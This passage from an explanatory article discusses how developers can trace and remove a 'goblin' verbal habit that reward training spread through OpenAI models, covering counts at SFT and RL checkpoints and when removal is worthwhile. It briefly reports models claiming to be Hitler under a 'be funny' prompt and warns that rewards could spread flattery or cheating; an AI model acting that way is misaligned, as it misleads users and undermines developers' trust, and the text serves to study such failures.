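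These prompts should include some that resemble the original training, even if the product no longer uses them. For ChatGPT, that means testing newer models with the published part of the Nerdy prompt and with casual questions that invite jokes. Dubiński and colleagues' results show that standard questions are not enough. Their results also varied between training runs. Under the "be funny" prompt, some models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so in 90% of answers, so a repair that works in one run should be tested again after the next.

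The count should also include related words, such as the raccoons and pigeons that accompanied OpenAI's goblins. The investigator should choose these words before the repair, then search all words for new increases afterwards, because a reward that still favours whimsy could make a different word common. Each word should return to its background rate, not to zero, since some uses are legitimate. The investigator can use the same responses to check whether the repair damaged anything the developer wanted to keep, such as accuracy or a playful tone.

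Finally, the developer should repeat the count in the next model, at the checkpoints after SFT and after RL. A rise after SFT would point to old responses in the data, and a rise after RL would suggest that a reward still favours the word. To learn which repair worked, developers could make small test runs that each leave out one repair, since they rarely have time to train a separate model for each.

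### When a harmless habit is worth removing

OpenAI wrote that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be "harmless, even charming". Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, joked about training GPT-6 with "Extra goblins". Some users would miss the creatures, and removing the habit too aggressively could make the model's style duller or make it reluctant to write about fantasy.

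Whether the habit is worth removing depends partly on where and how often it appears. Mentioning a goblin in a casual chat is harmless, but in a medical answer or a company's code comments it makes the model look careless. Frequency matters because a joke stops being funny when it turns up in every conversation.

A habit that stays at one response in 10,000 can wait, but one that becomes more common with each model is more urgent, because it will be harder to remove once it is in more of the training data. A developer can estimate which kind it has by comparing how often the habit appears in the last few releases.

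The cause of the habit may deserve more attention than the word "goblin" itself. If a reward for one personality changed how the model wrote for everyone, worse habits, such as flattery or cheating, could spread the same way. That justifies an investigation even if the developer decides to let the model keep using the word.

The effort required also depends on timing. Retraining a finished model to remove a harmless word is hard to justify, since it could introduce new problems. Correcting the reward and the data before the next training run takes much less effort. Until then, developers can instruct the model to avoid the word in products where it is a nuisance.
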